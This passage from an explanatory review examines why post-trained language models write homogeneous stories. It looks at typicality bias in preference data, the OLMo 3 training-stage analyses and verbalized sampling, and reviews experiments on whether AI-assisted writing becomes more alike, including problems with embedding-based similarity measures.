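The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its model, OLMo 3, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. The post-training data included 78,958 stories, and only 3,053 of these (3.9%) contained any of the 11 words. The words were more common in the data for the later stages:

| Training stage | Stories | Share with any of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
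| Fine-tuning | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

These rates seem to point to preferences and rewards as a cause, but they cover only the preferred text in each DPO pair. DPO reinforces whatever distinguishes the preferred text from the rejected one, so if the rejected stories mention lighthouses just as often, the pairs wouldn't teach a model to write about them. Counting the same words in both texts would be an easy check.

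The jump from 3.9% to 88.3% probably also overstates how much training amplified the pattern. Many of the training stories answer real users' requests, often for fan fiction, so they are less likely to include the name Elias. The 11 words may be much more common in stories that answer a bare "Write a story".

Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the other stories, which would leave the lighthouse keeper as a safe default. They didn't retrain the model without the 3,053 stories, so they don't know whether those stories caused the pattern.

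### A preference for the typical

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute this narrowing to the people who label preference pairs. Annotators may choose the more typical of two equally good texts because people tend to prefer text that is familiar (the mere exposure effect) or easy to process. A reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will also learn this typicality bias.

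Zhang and colleagues write the learned reward as

reward(y) = quality(y) + a × log p_base(y),

where p_base(y) is the probability that the raw, or base, model writes text y, and a is the strength of the bias. As before, b is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model, and the optimum is proportional to p_base(y) × e^(reward(y)/b). Since e^((a/b) × log p_base(y)) equals p_base(y)^(a/b), inserting the reward gives

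p*(y) ∝ p_base(y)^(1 + a/b) × e^(quality(y)/b).

Suppose the base model begins a story with one of three equally good openings, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a equals b, the power is 2:

- The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38.
- Dividing by 0.38 gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

The chance that two stories share an opening rises from 38% to 50%. With a power of 5, the first opening would appear 92% of the time. The openings are equally good, so the loss of variety brings no gain in quality. If one opening were much better, the quality term could outweigh the bias. Ties in quality are probably common in fiction, where a prompt has many good answers.

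Typicality bias differs from a preference for celebrated work because it favors text to which the base model assigns high probability. Canonical novels are harder than most to predict, at least for GPT-2, so a reward with a strong typicality bias could make a model's writing less like the canon.

### How strong the bias is

Zhang and colleagues estimated a, the weight of typicality in people's ratings, from HelpSteer, a collection of chat answers that people rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability also got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by 17 to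 19 percentage points when the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

The formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, but Zhang and colleagues estimated a from the average per token, so the extra power should be a/b divided by the number of tokens. With a at 0.57, b at 0.1 and 500 tokens, the total power is only 1.01. The effect can still be large, because small differences per token add up over a long text. Suppose a base model writes two kinds of answer equally often, and one kind is more typical by one standard deviation of the differences in HelpSteer. At b = 0.1, the trained model would write the more typical kind about 33 times as often as the other.

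The coefficient α may reflect more than a preference for typical text. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, completeness and length, and a clear answer may be both more helpful and easier to predict. Zhang and colleagues report that five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs from four datasets. This second test doesn't control for quality at all, and GPT-4 rather than people labeled one of the datasets.

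Chat answers are also a poor guide to stories. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, had 28 models continue professional short stories, including ones from *The New Yorker*, and compared each continuation with the writer's next sentence. The writers' sentences were typically two to four times as surprising to a model as its own. A model assigns high probability to its own sentences, but the gap remained on measures designed to correct for this. More surprising writing also tended to get higher quality scores, with diminishing returns at the extreme. If annotators prefer typical stories, their labels tend to favor lower-quality fiction, but we can't tell from HelpSteer whether they do.

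Sui found a larger gap in post-trained models than in their base versions. Nik Khah and Bahreini likewise found that post-training made stories more predictable. Neither result shows that annotators' taste was responsible.

### Asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, *verbalized sampling*, needs no further training. The user asks for five jokes and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. They argue that a request for one joke tends to produce the most typical joke, while a request for a distribution produces something closer to the base model's full range.

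They scored the variety of the results from 0 (identical in meaning) to 100, averaged across models:

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a plain list produced 59% to 89% of the gain. But when human raters scored the dissimilarity of stories on a 4-point scale, the plain list barely improved on single requests (2.76 against 2.74), while verbalized sampling, which asks for a list with probabilities, reached 3.06. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), however, reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all possible answers, or worse.

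The paper reports that the method improved human evaluation scores by 25.7%, but those scores measure how different the poems seemed, not how good they were. An LLM judge scored quality. The basic version of the method lowered the quality scores somewhat, though less for larger models, and a version that had the model reason first could raise them.

Zhang and colleagues also followed a 70-billion-parameter model through training. With single requests, its variety score fell from 22.5 before post-training to 5.3 after DPO, but with verbalized sampling it stayed near 15. Much of the variety was evidently still available, but single requests didn't elicit it.

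Changing the sampling settings may not restore variety lost in training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for an even choice among options, more than 94% of calls gave the same one. In some cases the top option led by over 14 units of log-probability, or odds of more than a million to one. Doubling the temperature would halve that lead, leaving odds of about 1,100 to 1.

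Banning overused words can lead models to overuse new ones. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested several remedies on 20 models. When common names such as Elara were banned, the models settled on other names, many of them invented. It worked better to have a model write the story with blanks for the names and suggest several sets of names with probabilities, then let a program choose among them. This cut the chance that two characters shared a name by 89%, and penalizing names that had already appeared raised the reduction to 95%. The method changes only names, so the same kinds of characters and settings could still recur.

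### Narrowing without a reward

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, looked for the stage at which variety disappears. They used versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model from each stage of training, collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The changes below are in percentage points of the base model's variety:

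| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from about 2.3 million answers by two other models. Its variety fell most sharply while it was learning to copy these answers, before DPO or any reward-based training. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and then learned from a broader set of sources, which raised its variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's. DPO then removed more than a third of that variety. For the most part, the final stage gives little information about taste, because it rewarded results that a program could verify.

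For stories, the effective number of different answers among the 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 in both versions. Think's stories became more alike even though their vocabulary became more varied, so a developer who counted only distinct words and phrases would have seen an improvement.

Some of the lost variety was probably worthless, because base models often wander off the subject. An LLM judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, though such judges may favor the style of trained models. The models trained only with reinforcement learning kept almost all their variety in stories, but the judge preferred their stories to the base model's just half the time.

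For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues could separate the removal of errors from real narrowing. Among correct answers alone, about 83% of the loss of variety remained on a test of following instructions, but less than 10% remained on one coding test. Stories have no correct answers, so nobody can make the same calculation for them.

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about fine-tuning. The models they fine-tuned produced less varied output when trained on more examples, and also when they fit the examples more closely. In two families of released models, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after post-training the order reversed. The released models had also gone through preference training, so the reversal can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone.

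Fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divided the chance that two of a model's answers to the same prompt match by the same chance for the target human answers. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do. On programming problems, where they measured similarity instead of exact matches, four models started with ratios between 0.74 and 1.64, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved them toward 1 from both sides. On three opinion surveys, three of the four models started between 1.6 and 2.9, and all four ended close to 1.

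Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two chances can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human answers and the model's, so a model that learns its data well enough must be about as varied as the data. This agrees with Springer and colleagues' result if the examples in that study were narrower than the base model's output. Training on a large, varied collection of human stories might widen a model's range, but Skobelev and colleagues didn't test fiction.

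Other researchers attribute the loss of variety to preference training. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work on narrative generation in which direct preference optimization (DPO) caused the steepest drop. Differences in training data may explain the disagreement, since the two model versions that Karouzos's team tested went through the same stages but lost variety at different points.

### Different models, similar stories

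*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that different models give similar answers to open-ended requests. It also found that models' ratings of answers matched people's less well where people's tastes diverged. One would expect this from a reward that assigns each text a single score. If half of readers love a strange story and half hate it, its average score can equal that of a story everyone finds acceptable, and even a slight bias toward the typical would then favor the acceptable story.

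Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute several of the original hivemind study's results. Their reanalysis contradicts its main example, that models' metaphors for time fell into two clusters. They also object to its baseline, the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, because any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this. They also found that prompting reliably increased variety, whereas the original study had called for changes to training. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

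Comparing models' stories with human fiction shows more clearly what the models have in common. For *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) took 10,272 human stories from published anthologies, had a model infer a prompt from each, and gave the prompts to five leading models. The human and generated stories totalled 61,608. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five models, then described every story using 304 features of plot, time, character, style and so on.

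The five models' stories resembled one another more than they resembled the human ones. Narrators explained the theme in 77% of AI stories and 52% of human ones. 79% of AI stories had no subplot, compared with 57% of human ones. Editing out clichés and purple prose hardly affected a classifier that recognized AI stories by their narrative features.

Russell and colleagues found that AI stories conveyed emotion through physical sensations and bodily metaphors 81% of the time, compared with 38% for human stories. Human authors named the emotion in 29% of stories, and the models did so in only 8%. The models follow "show, don't tell" much more strictly than published authors do, at least for feelings. A reward that favored showing could produce this exaggeration, but so could fine-tuning on answers that already conveyed emotion this way. The study compared only finished models, so it can't establish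 which was the cause.

Human stories were also more spread out. Among the six stories for a prompt, the human one was the most unusual 57.8% of the time, against 16.7% by chance. But the comparison favors the humans in two ways. Many authors wrote the human stories, while each model wrote more than 10,000. Because AI stories made up five-sixths of the collection, a human story would also tend to have fewer close neighbors even if human stories were no more varied. Comparing each model with one prolific author, in samples of equal size, would be fairer.

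### Training for variety

Developers can also make variety a goal of training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several ways to do this. One method selects preference pairs so that good but rare answers aren't lost, another gives unusual answers more weight, and a third rewards novelty and surprise along with usefulness.

If typicality bias were the only problem and developers knew a, they could subtract a × log p_base(y) from the reward and leave only quality. Subtracting too much would flatten the base model's probabilities instead of sharpening them. Suppose a base model writes one of three good openings 99% of the time, in the same proportions as before, and one of 1,000 equally likely garbled openings the other 1%. If the correction lowers the power on these probabilities to 0.5, garbled openings will make up about 65% of the output, unless the quality term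 penalizes them.

How much quality a model loses when it is trained for variety depends on how well the scorer detects bad writing. Detecting bad output is easiest when a program can check the answer, as in math and code, where *PRISM* (2026) reports preserving variety during reinforcement learning. For fiction, a developer could reward rare stories only if they pass a minimum quality score. But a judge like the one that gave every AI story a perfect score for creativity would pass almost any story, and the small judges that rated scrambled words as more creative would favor nonsense.

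Springer and colleagues aim to preserve variety without rewarding rarity. They label each document in the original training data with its topic and other details, so the model learns to produce a wide range of labels. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to write an answer for a given label, without adjusting how it chooses labels. To write a story, the model picks a label and then follows it. On stories, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in variety between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model. Springer and colleagues also report a better balance of variety and quality than ordinary fine-tuning gives, so some of the usual loss of variety seems avoidable. But the method requires changing the original training, which makes it expensive to apply to an existing model.

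### How much learned rewards explain

In each of the two Olmo versions, the stages that reduced variety did so by a total of 66 percentage points. DPO accounted for 4 of these points (6%) in Think and 23 (35%) in Instruct. These figures are averages over 15 tasks for one small model, and some of Instruct's preference pairs came from a GPT model's judgments, so they are only a rough guide to how human taste affects fiction.

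These findings probably understate the influence of learned rewards. DPO can't remove variety that fine-tuning has already removed, and the example answers used for fine-tuning came from models that had already gone through post-training. If rewards had narrowed those models' writing, fine-tuning would have passed the narrowness on. The name Elias may have spread between companies' models in the same way, though only the Allen Institute's data can be inspected.

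Learned rewards therefore cause some of the narrowing, but on this evidence they aren't its main direct cause. Typicality bias can explain only part of their effect, and the evidence for it comes mostly from chat answers. Celebrated works explain even less of the narrowing. The lighthouse keepers called Elias in the models' stories are rare in published novels, and the models' stories differ from anthologized fiction in consistent ways. A rubric drawn from such fiction could still make stories more alike, but testing that would require training the same model with and without the rubric and comparing how varied the stories are.

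## Sameness in writing done with AI help

In most experiments, writing with a model that has a narrow range makes people's work more alike, though often only slightly, and the result depends on what the assistant contributes. This narrowing isn't inevitable, because writers can reject a suggestion, rework it or use it only to get started.

### A raw model and a feedback-tuned one

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) is one of the oldest experiments in this area and the one that bears most directly on learned rewards. In it, 38 freelance writers produced 300 argumentative essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer completed three essays of about 300 words: one alone, one with the base model GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, a related model that OpenAI had trained on human feedback.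 Pressing the tab key brought up five possible continuations. Writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times per assisted essay, but they could reject all of them.

They used the two models about equally, accepting a suggestion roughly 70% of the time, and each model supplied about a third of the final text. Padmakumar and He then had another model summarize every essay as a list of key points. They measured how much wording each list shared with the lists for other essays on the same topic, from 0 to 1, and what share of all the points were distinct:

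| How people wrote | Overlap between essays | Distinct key points |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.154 | 79.2% |
| With the raw model | 0.158 | 77.9% |
| With the feedback-tuned model | 0.166 | 73.8% |

Only the feedback-tuned model raised the overlap significantly. The increase was 8%, a small effect, and the essays written with this model had the highest typical overlap on seven of the ten topics. The test for overlap probably overstates the certainty, because it treats the essays' scores as independent even though each essay affects the scores of the nine others in its group. But a test that randomly reshuffled the essays between groups also found significantly fewer distinct points with the feedback-tuned model.

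The sameness came from the model's text. When a writer asked for help, the feedback-tuned model's five suggestions overlapped by 0.20 on average, and the raw model's by 0.11. The passages people wrote themselves were about as varied with either model. People apparently didn't start to write like the assistant after using it for one essay, though they might after months of use.

This experiment is relevant to learned rewards because it compared a raw model with the preference-trained InstructGPT, while the writers, the topics and the amount of help stayed much the same. Its result points to post-training as a whole, not specifically to the reward, because InstructGPT was also fine-tuned on example answers, the stage that removed most of the variety from one version of Olmo. The two models may have differed in their original training as well.

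### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers plot ideas from a model and let them write the stories themselves. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports that the stories written with AI ideas were rated more creative but were more similar to one another, which is probably the best-known result in this field. It adds that other researchers found the same convergence when people brainstormed with ChatGPT.

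Doshi and Hauser measured similarity with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They scored each story by its average similarity to the others in its group. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) reanalyzed the 293 stories and report that seeing one AI idea raised this score by 0.56 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical assisted story was closer to its peers than about 71% of unassisted stories were to theirs.

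Stories can improve one by one and still converge. Suppose that writers working alone choose among 100 equally likely plots, so two writers choose the same plot 1% of the time. Now half of them take a plot from an assistant that always offers one of the same five. Even if all five are excellent, two writers now match 5.75% of the time:

- Both take the assistant's plot (a 25% chance) and get the same one of five: 5%.
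- Only one takes the assistant's plot (a 50% chance), and the other happens to think of it: 0.5%.
- Both work alone (a 25% chance) and match: 0.25%.

If the assistant drew on 50 plots instead of five, the total would be only 1.25%. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) makes this objection to Doshi and Hauser's design, in which every assisted writer saw ideas from a similar set. Homogenization was milder when the same method was repeated with ideas from a range of AI personas.

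Stories might also converge if all the writers saw the same few plots by a human author. Students who saw three example creatures copied their tails and antennae without any help from AI. A control group given such plots would show how much of the effect is due to AI and how much to writers seeing the same ideas.

Writers who do more of the planning themselves may avoid this sameness. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024) had GPT-4o sort stories into nine popular genres, then measured how similar the stories' genres were. Similarity was 0.532 for stories written without AI, and not significantly different (0.533 and 0.527) in two groups where people still helped find and outline the ideas. It rose to about 0.59 where people left that work to the AI. Genre is a coarse measure, however, because stories in the same genre may have nothing else in common, and stories in different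 genres can share characters.

### When the default answer is pizza

The range of writing an assistant suggests also suits some writers better than others. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each person wrote four short pieces in English: three about a favorite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks off. GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time to 65 of them as they typed.

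The most common suggestions included "is pizza because" and "is sushi because" for the food essay, and "is christmas because" for the festival essay. With these suggestions, Indian participants wrote more like Americans. Even when they wrote about Indian food and festivals, they tended to describe them from what the researchers call a Western gaze.

GPT-4o supplied 53% of the text in the Indian participants' assisted essays and 42% in the Americans'. The Indian participants also edited suggestions in slightly more of their essays, and each accepted suggestion sped up their writing less. They apparently relied more on the assistant even though it suited them less well, possibly because English was a second language for most of them, which would make ready-made phrases more tempting.

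This is the clearest case of a dominant norm acting as the standard, although nobody had told the model that American essays were better. When the researchers instructed the model to give American suggestions, its behavior changed little. It did offer Indian suggestions once the writer had mentioned something Indian. The norm therefore works as a default, with the most influence at the start of a text, before the writer has given the model other cues.

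The experiment fits a preference for the typical better than a preference for the famous, because pizza is common but no canon celebrates it. Since the experiment tested only one finished model, it can't show whether the default came from the original training text or from post-training. Some of its statistics also look more precise than a sample of 118 people allows. For example, when Agarwal and colleagues compared the two countries' unassisted essays, they counted pairs of essays instead of people, which turned 24 Indian writers into 1,104 observations.

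### One assistant or two

Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, tested newer models and a possible remedy. They analyzed creative and argumentative essays by 247 people, who had about five minutes per essay. Some people wrote alone, some had one assistant (Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2), and some had both models in different roles. For the creative essay, one model commented on imagination and voice, and the other on craft and structure. The assistants gave feedback of up to 50 words at a time.

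GPT-5.2 scored the essays from 1 to 5. To compare ideas, the researchers had a model extract the key points from each essay and calculated the average similarity of their embeddings:

| Help available | Gain in quality score | Similarity of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.735 |
| One assistant | 0.33 | 0.748 |
| Two assistants with different roles | 0.23 | 0.737 |

Ideas written with one assistant were significantly more similar to each other than ideas written without help (p = 0.033), while ideas written with two assistants were about as varied as those written alone. The direct comparison between one assistant and two narrowly missed significance (p = 0.065), so the advantage of using two is only suggestive. If the advantage is real, it may come from the second model, the assistants' different roles, or both. Giving two copies of the same model different roles would help separate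 these explanations.

The people with one assistant didn't all have the same one, so the experiment may understate how similar writing becomes when everyone uses a single model. The quality gains are less certain than they look because GPT-5.2 scored some essays it had helped improve, though its scores agreed fairly well with those of two human raters on a sample of 83. More people in the two-assistant group reported feeling overwhelmed or confused, which may make this remedy less appealing.

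Small changes in design can evidently alter the outcome. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticizes earlier research for testing only a few fixed combinations of assistants, tasks and users, which makes it hard to predict the results of other combinations.

### Three ways to ask for an improvement

The wording of a request is one such choice. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 existing student essays about car-free cities or the US Electoral College, using three different prompts for each essay. One prompt just asked the model to improve the essay. Another asked for a stronger argument, counterarguments with rebuttals, and clearer links between paragraphs. The third invited the model to rewrite the essay in its own way.

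GPT-5 then scored every essay for quality and for five features of its structure. Average quality rose from 2.69 to between 4.23 and 4.74 on a 6-point scale. The table shows how much the variance of four of the other scores changed, so a negative number means that the essays became more alike:

| Feature | "Improve this" | Specific instructions | "In your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | −78% | −68% | −69% |
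| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |

Cohesion scores became nearly the same. Under the simplest prompt, the least cohesive third of the essays rose from 2.09 to 4.07 on a 5-point scale, while the most cohesive third rose from 3.49 to 4.12. The specific instructions made the essays more varied in depth of argument, and the two vaguer prompts made them less varied.

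Inoshita and colleagues conclude that homogenization depends on how people use AI and isn't intrinsic to it. Their results support this only for the spread of the scores, which differs from variety of content. The viewpoint score, for instance, measures how many perspectives an essay includes and how well it integrates them, but not what they are. If the model gave a thousand essays the same counterargument and left the others with one perspective, the scores would spread out while the essays grew more alike. The convergence in cohesion could also come partly from the judge giving a 4 to anything well organized.

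No students took part in the rewriting. A student who asked for help with one paragraph, or who rejected half of the changes, would probably end up with something closer to the original.

### Forty-four years of conference papers

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review research that found declining stylistic variety on Reddit, in scientific writing and in peer-reviewed journals, where people use AI tools as they please. They argue that models reinforce dominant styles, which people then absorb and reproduce.

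However, *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) concludes that prose did not homogenize at CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction. The study analyzed 14,262 papers from every meeting between 1982 and 2026. The 2024 meeting was the first for which researchers could have used ChatGPT to write their submissions. From 2021–2023 to 2024–2026, a standard measure of vocabulary variety rose by 18.9%, and sentence length varied as much as before.

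Vocabulary variety is weak evidence for that conclusion because it measures how soon a single paper starts repeating its words, and papers could all use a rich vocabulary and still sound alike. Kosch and colleagues also ran a more direct test, measuring the share of four-word phrases that appeared in at least two of 25 randomly drawn papers from the same year. That share was between 0.37% and 0.41% from 2009 to 2020 and between 0.42% and 0.45% every year from 2021 to 2025, then fell to 0.39% in 2026.

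Shared phrasing increased, but the increase began three meetings too early for ChatGPT to have started it, and it disappeared when AI use was probably at its highest. Some words associated with AI also rose and then fell. "Delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. Perhaps authors learned to remove it, or newer models used it less. But "underscore" kept rising over the same years, from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23.

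The papers did change in other ways. A classifier given only function words, such as "of" and "where", could tell papers written before 2024 from those written after much better than it could for 2014. But a field's style can change without its papers becoming more alike.

### Traces of a native language

Another way to look for convergence is to see whether a writer's first language still shows in their English. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained two classifiers to guess the first language of researchers from their papers' titles and abstracts. The eight options included American and British English as separate categories. They tested the classifiers on 400 computational linguistics papers from each of three periods:

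| Period | First classifier correct | Second classifier correct |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| 2016–2022 | 65.0% | 62.8% |
| 2023–2025 | 63.3% | 59.0% |

Most of the decline came before ChatGPT could have affected more than a few papers. Utami and Sasano connect the decline to neural machine translation, which Google introduced in 2016. The later drop isn't statistically significant for either classifier, but there are so few papers that the second classifier's results are compatible with a further decline of up to about 10 percentage points.

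Japanese and British authors became much harder to identify, and the second classifier usually mistook British abstracts for American ones. Chinese authors remained about as easy to identify or became easier. Utami and Sasano speculate that this is because many Chinese authors use Chinese models, but they have no data on which tools the authors used.

The researchers had three models revise the abstracts, with requests ranging from light proofreading to a full improvement in fluency. The revisions reduced the classifiers' performance far more than the passage of time had. After GPT-4o revised the oldest abstracts, for example, the first classifier correctly identified 11% of the British ones, down from 56%. Widespread rewriting could therefore remove many of the remaining traces. But the models revised every abstract in full, which not all authors have AI do.

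### What comparing years can't establish

Neither study of published papers can isolate the effect of AI, because too much else changed in the same years. CHI grew from 637 papers in 2022 to 1,703 in 2026, which brought in many new authors. It had also replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, the year several trends changed direction. Its subject matter had shifted toward AI as well. Topics and authors changed in similar ways in the study of abstracts. That study's classifiers were also trained on papers published up to 2021, so they may be worse at judging later ones.

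Researchers also don't know which authors used a model. If half of them did and their writing became more alike, while the other half reacted by writing more distinctively, average similarity might not change. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by running an experiment that assigns the assistant at random, but then they are studying five-minute essays by people recruited online.

### How length can pass for sameness

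Comparing years also requires a reliable measure of similarity. Kosch and colleagues initially found a decline in shared phrasing, but it came from the publisher's copyright notice, which their software had extracted more often from some years' papers than from others'. Liu and Shu report a more general problem with embeddings, the usual measure of similarity in this research.

Researchers usually compare two embeddings by their *cosine*. They multiply the numbers in matching positions, add up the results, and divide by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A cosine of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. To measure homogeneity, researchers average the cosine over all pairs of texts.

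Suppose each embedding has three numbers. The first is large for almost any English text and grows as the text gets longer, while the other two represent the subject. Take one text about gardening and one about tax:

- As short texts, they might be (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1). Their cosine is 9/10, or 0.90.
- As longer texts, they might be (6, 1, 0) and (6, 0, 1). Their cosine is 36/37, or 0.97.

The subjects are as different as before, but the similarity has risen because the texts are longer.

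Liu and Shu found this effect in a real model, DeBERTa, which had not been trained to compare meanings. They cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to several lengths, from its first 10 words to its first 150. The average cosine similarity was 0.904 at 10 words and 0.968 at 150. This difference is eight times the supposed rise in similarity among conservative Reddit users after late 2022, which Liu had reported in an earlier study.

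Those users' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. Similarity fell along with length and then leveled off. The original analysis extrapolated the fall, so the leveling off appeared to be a new tendency toward sameness. Liu and Shu checked this by replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length, with no connection to the original user or topic. The replacements reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals that the earlier study had reported.

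The opposite change in length caused the same mistake on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Answers on two technical sites seemed to become more alike after ChatGPT's release, but they had also become longer, and random answers of the same length showed at least as large an increase in similarity.

News events, like longer texts, can create false sameness. Reddit comments became more similar in weeks with major political news because people were discussing the same events. Researchers who compare the years before and after ChatGPT could easily mistake the effect of an eventful election year for an effect of AI.

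### Which findings survive

The problem is less general than Liu and Shu's title suggests. One model designed to compare sentences was almost unaffected by length, although another was strongly affected. Liu and Shu judged 10 of 31 studies to be at medium or higher risk from the problem: 6 of the 12 that compared different periods and 4 of the 19 that didn't. Random assignment helps, as long as AI assistance doesn't itself change the length of the texts.

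AI ideas made Doshi and Hauser's stories 10% to 17% longer. Liu and Shu still found that the stories were more alike with all three embedding models they tried, by 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 in the original study. With DeBERTa, the model most sensitive to length, the effect shrank to 0.21 after they controlled for length and was no longer quite significant (p = 0.06). The convergence is probably real, but may be smaller than the published figure.

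A common correction subtracts the average embedding from each text's embedding and then rescales the result to a standard length. This can do more harm than the original problem. When Liu and Shu applied it to the same stories, the AI-assisted ones appeared more varied than the others. Their embeddings were closer to the average to begin with, so subtracting it left little except noise, which the rescaling magnified.

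The other experiments don't depend much on this dispute. Padmakumar and He, whom Liu and Shu list among the researchers who compared embeddings, mainly measured shared wording, and the essays written with the two models had similar lengths. Agarwal and colleagues used embeddings, but their four groups wrote essays of similar length, and reading the essays also revealed the shift toward American subjects. Kumar and colleagues compared short key points using a model designed for sentences, which should reduce the risk, though the effect they found was small. The claims most in doubt are those about whole websites becoming more uniform since 2022.

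### When sameness is useful

Even with a reliable measure, we would not know whether a loss of variety matters. An email asking for two weeks off can resemble thousands of others without harming anyone, but a personal essay about a favorite festival loses much of its point if the assistant chooses the festival. Inoshita and colleagues likewise accept that students may benefit if weak essays become as cohesive as strong ones.

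In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) divide requests to models into eight types, and the kind of variety that is useful, if any, depends on the type. A question with one correct answer needs none. A mathematics problem should always have the same solution, but different methods may be helpful. Stories should vary in things like plot, setting and point of view, because changing only the vocabulary would leave readers with the same story.

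To test this scheme, the researchers asked people whether the two answers in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. LLM judges told which kind of difference to look for correlated better with the majority verdicts (0.90 to 0.94) than embeddings did (0.78). The advantage came mainly from factual and other simpler requests. On creative writing, embeddings scored 0.79, while the three judges scored 0.67, 0.74 and 0.87. These differences are uncertain because there were only 15 pairs for each type of request, but there is little sign that anyone has a dependable automatic measure of whether two stories are meaningfully different.

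### A shared assistant or a shared standard

The experiments give good evidence that people's writing can become more alike when they use the same assistant or see the same small set of AI ideas. They don't show that criteria drawn from celebrated works cause this. In the example with five plots, the writers' work became more alike because they shared a source, and this would have happened whether the assistant had learned from prizewinning novels, Reddit votes or only raw text.

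None of these experiments compared assistants trained with and without criteria learned from celebrated works. Padmakumar and He came closest, but their feedback-tuned model learned from hired raters' preferences instead.
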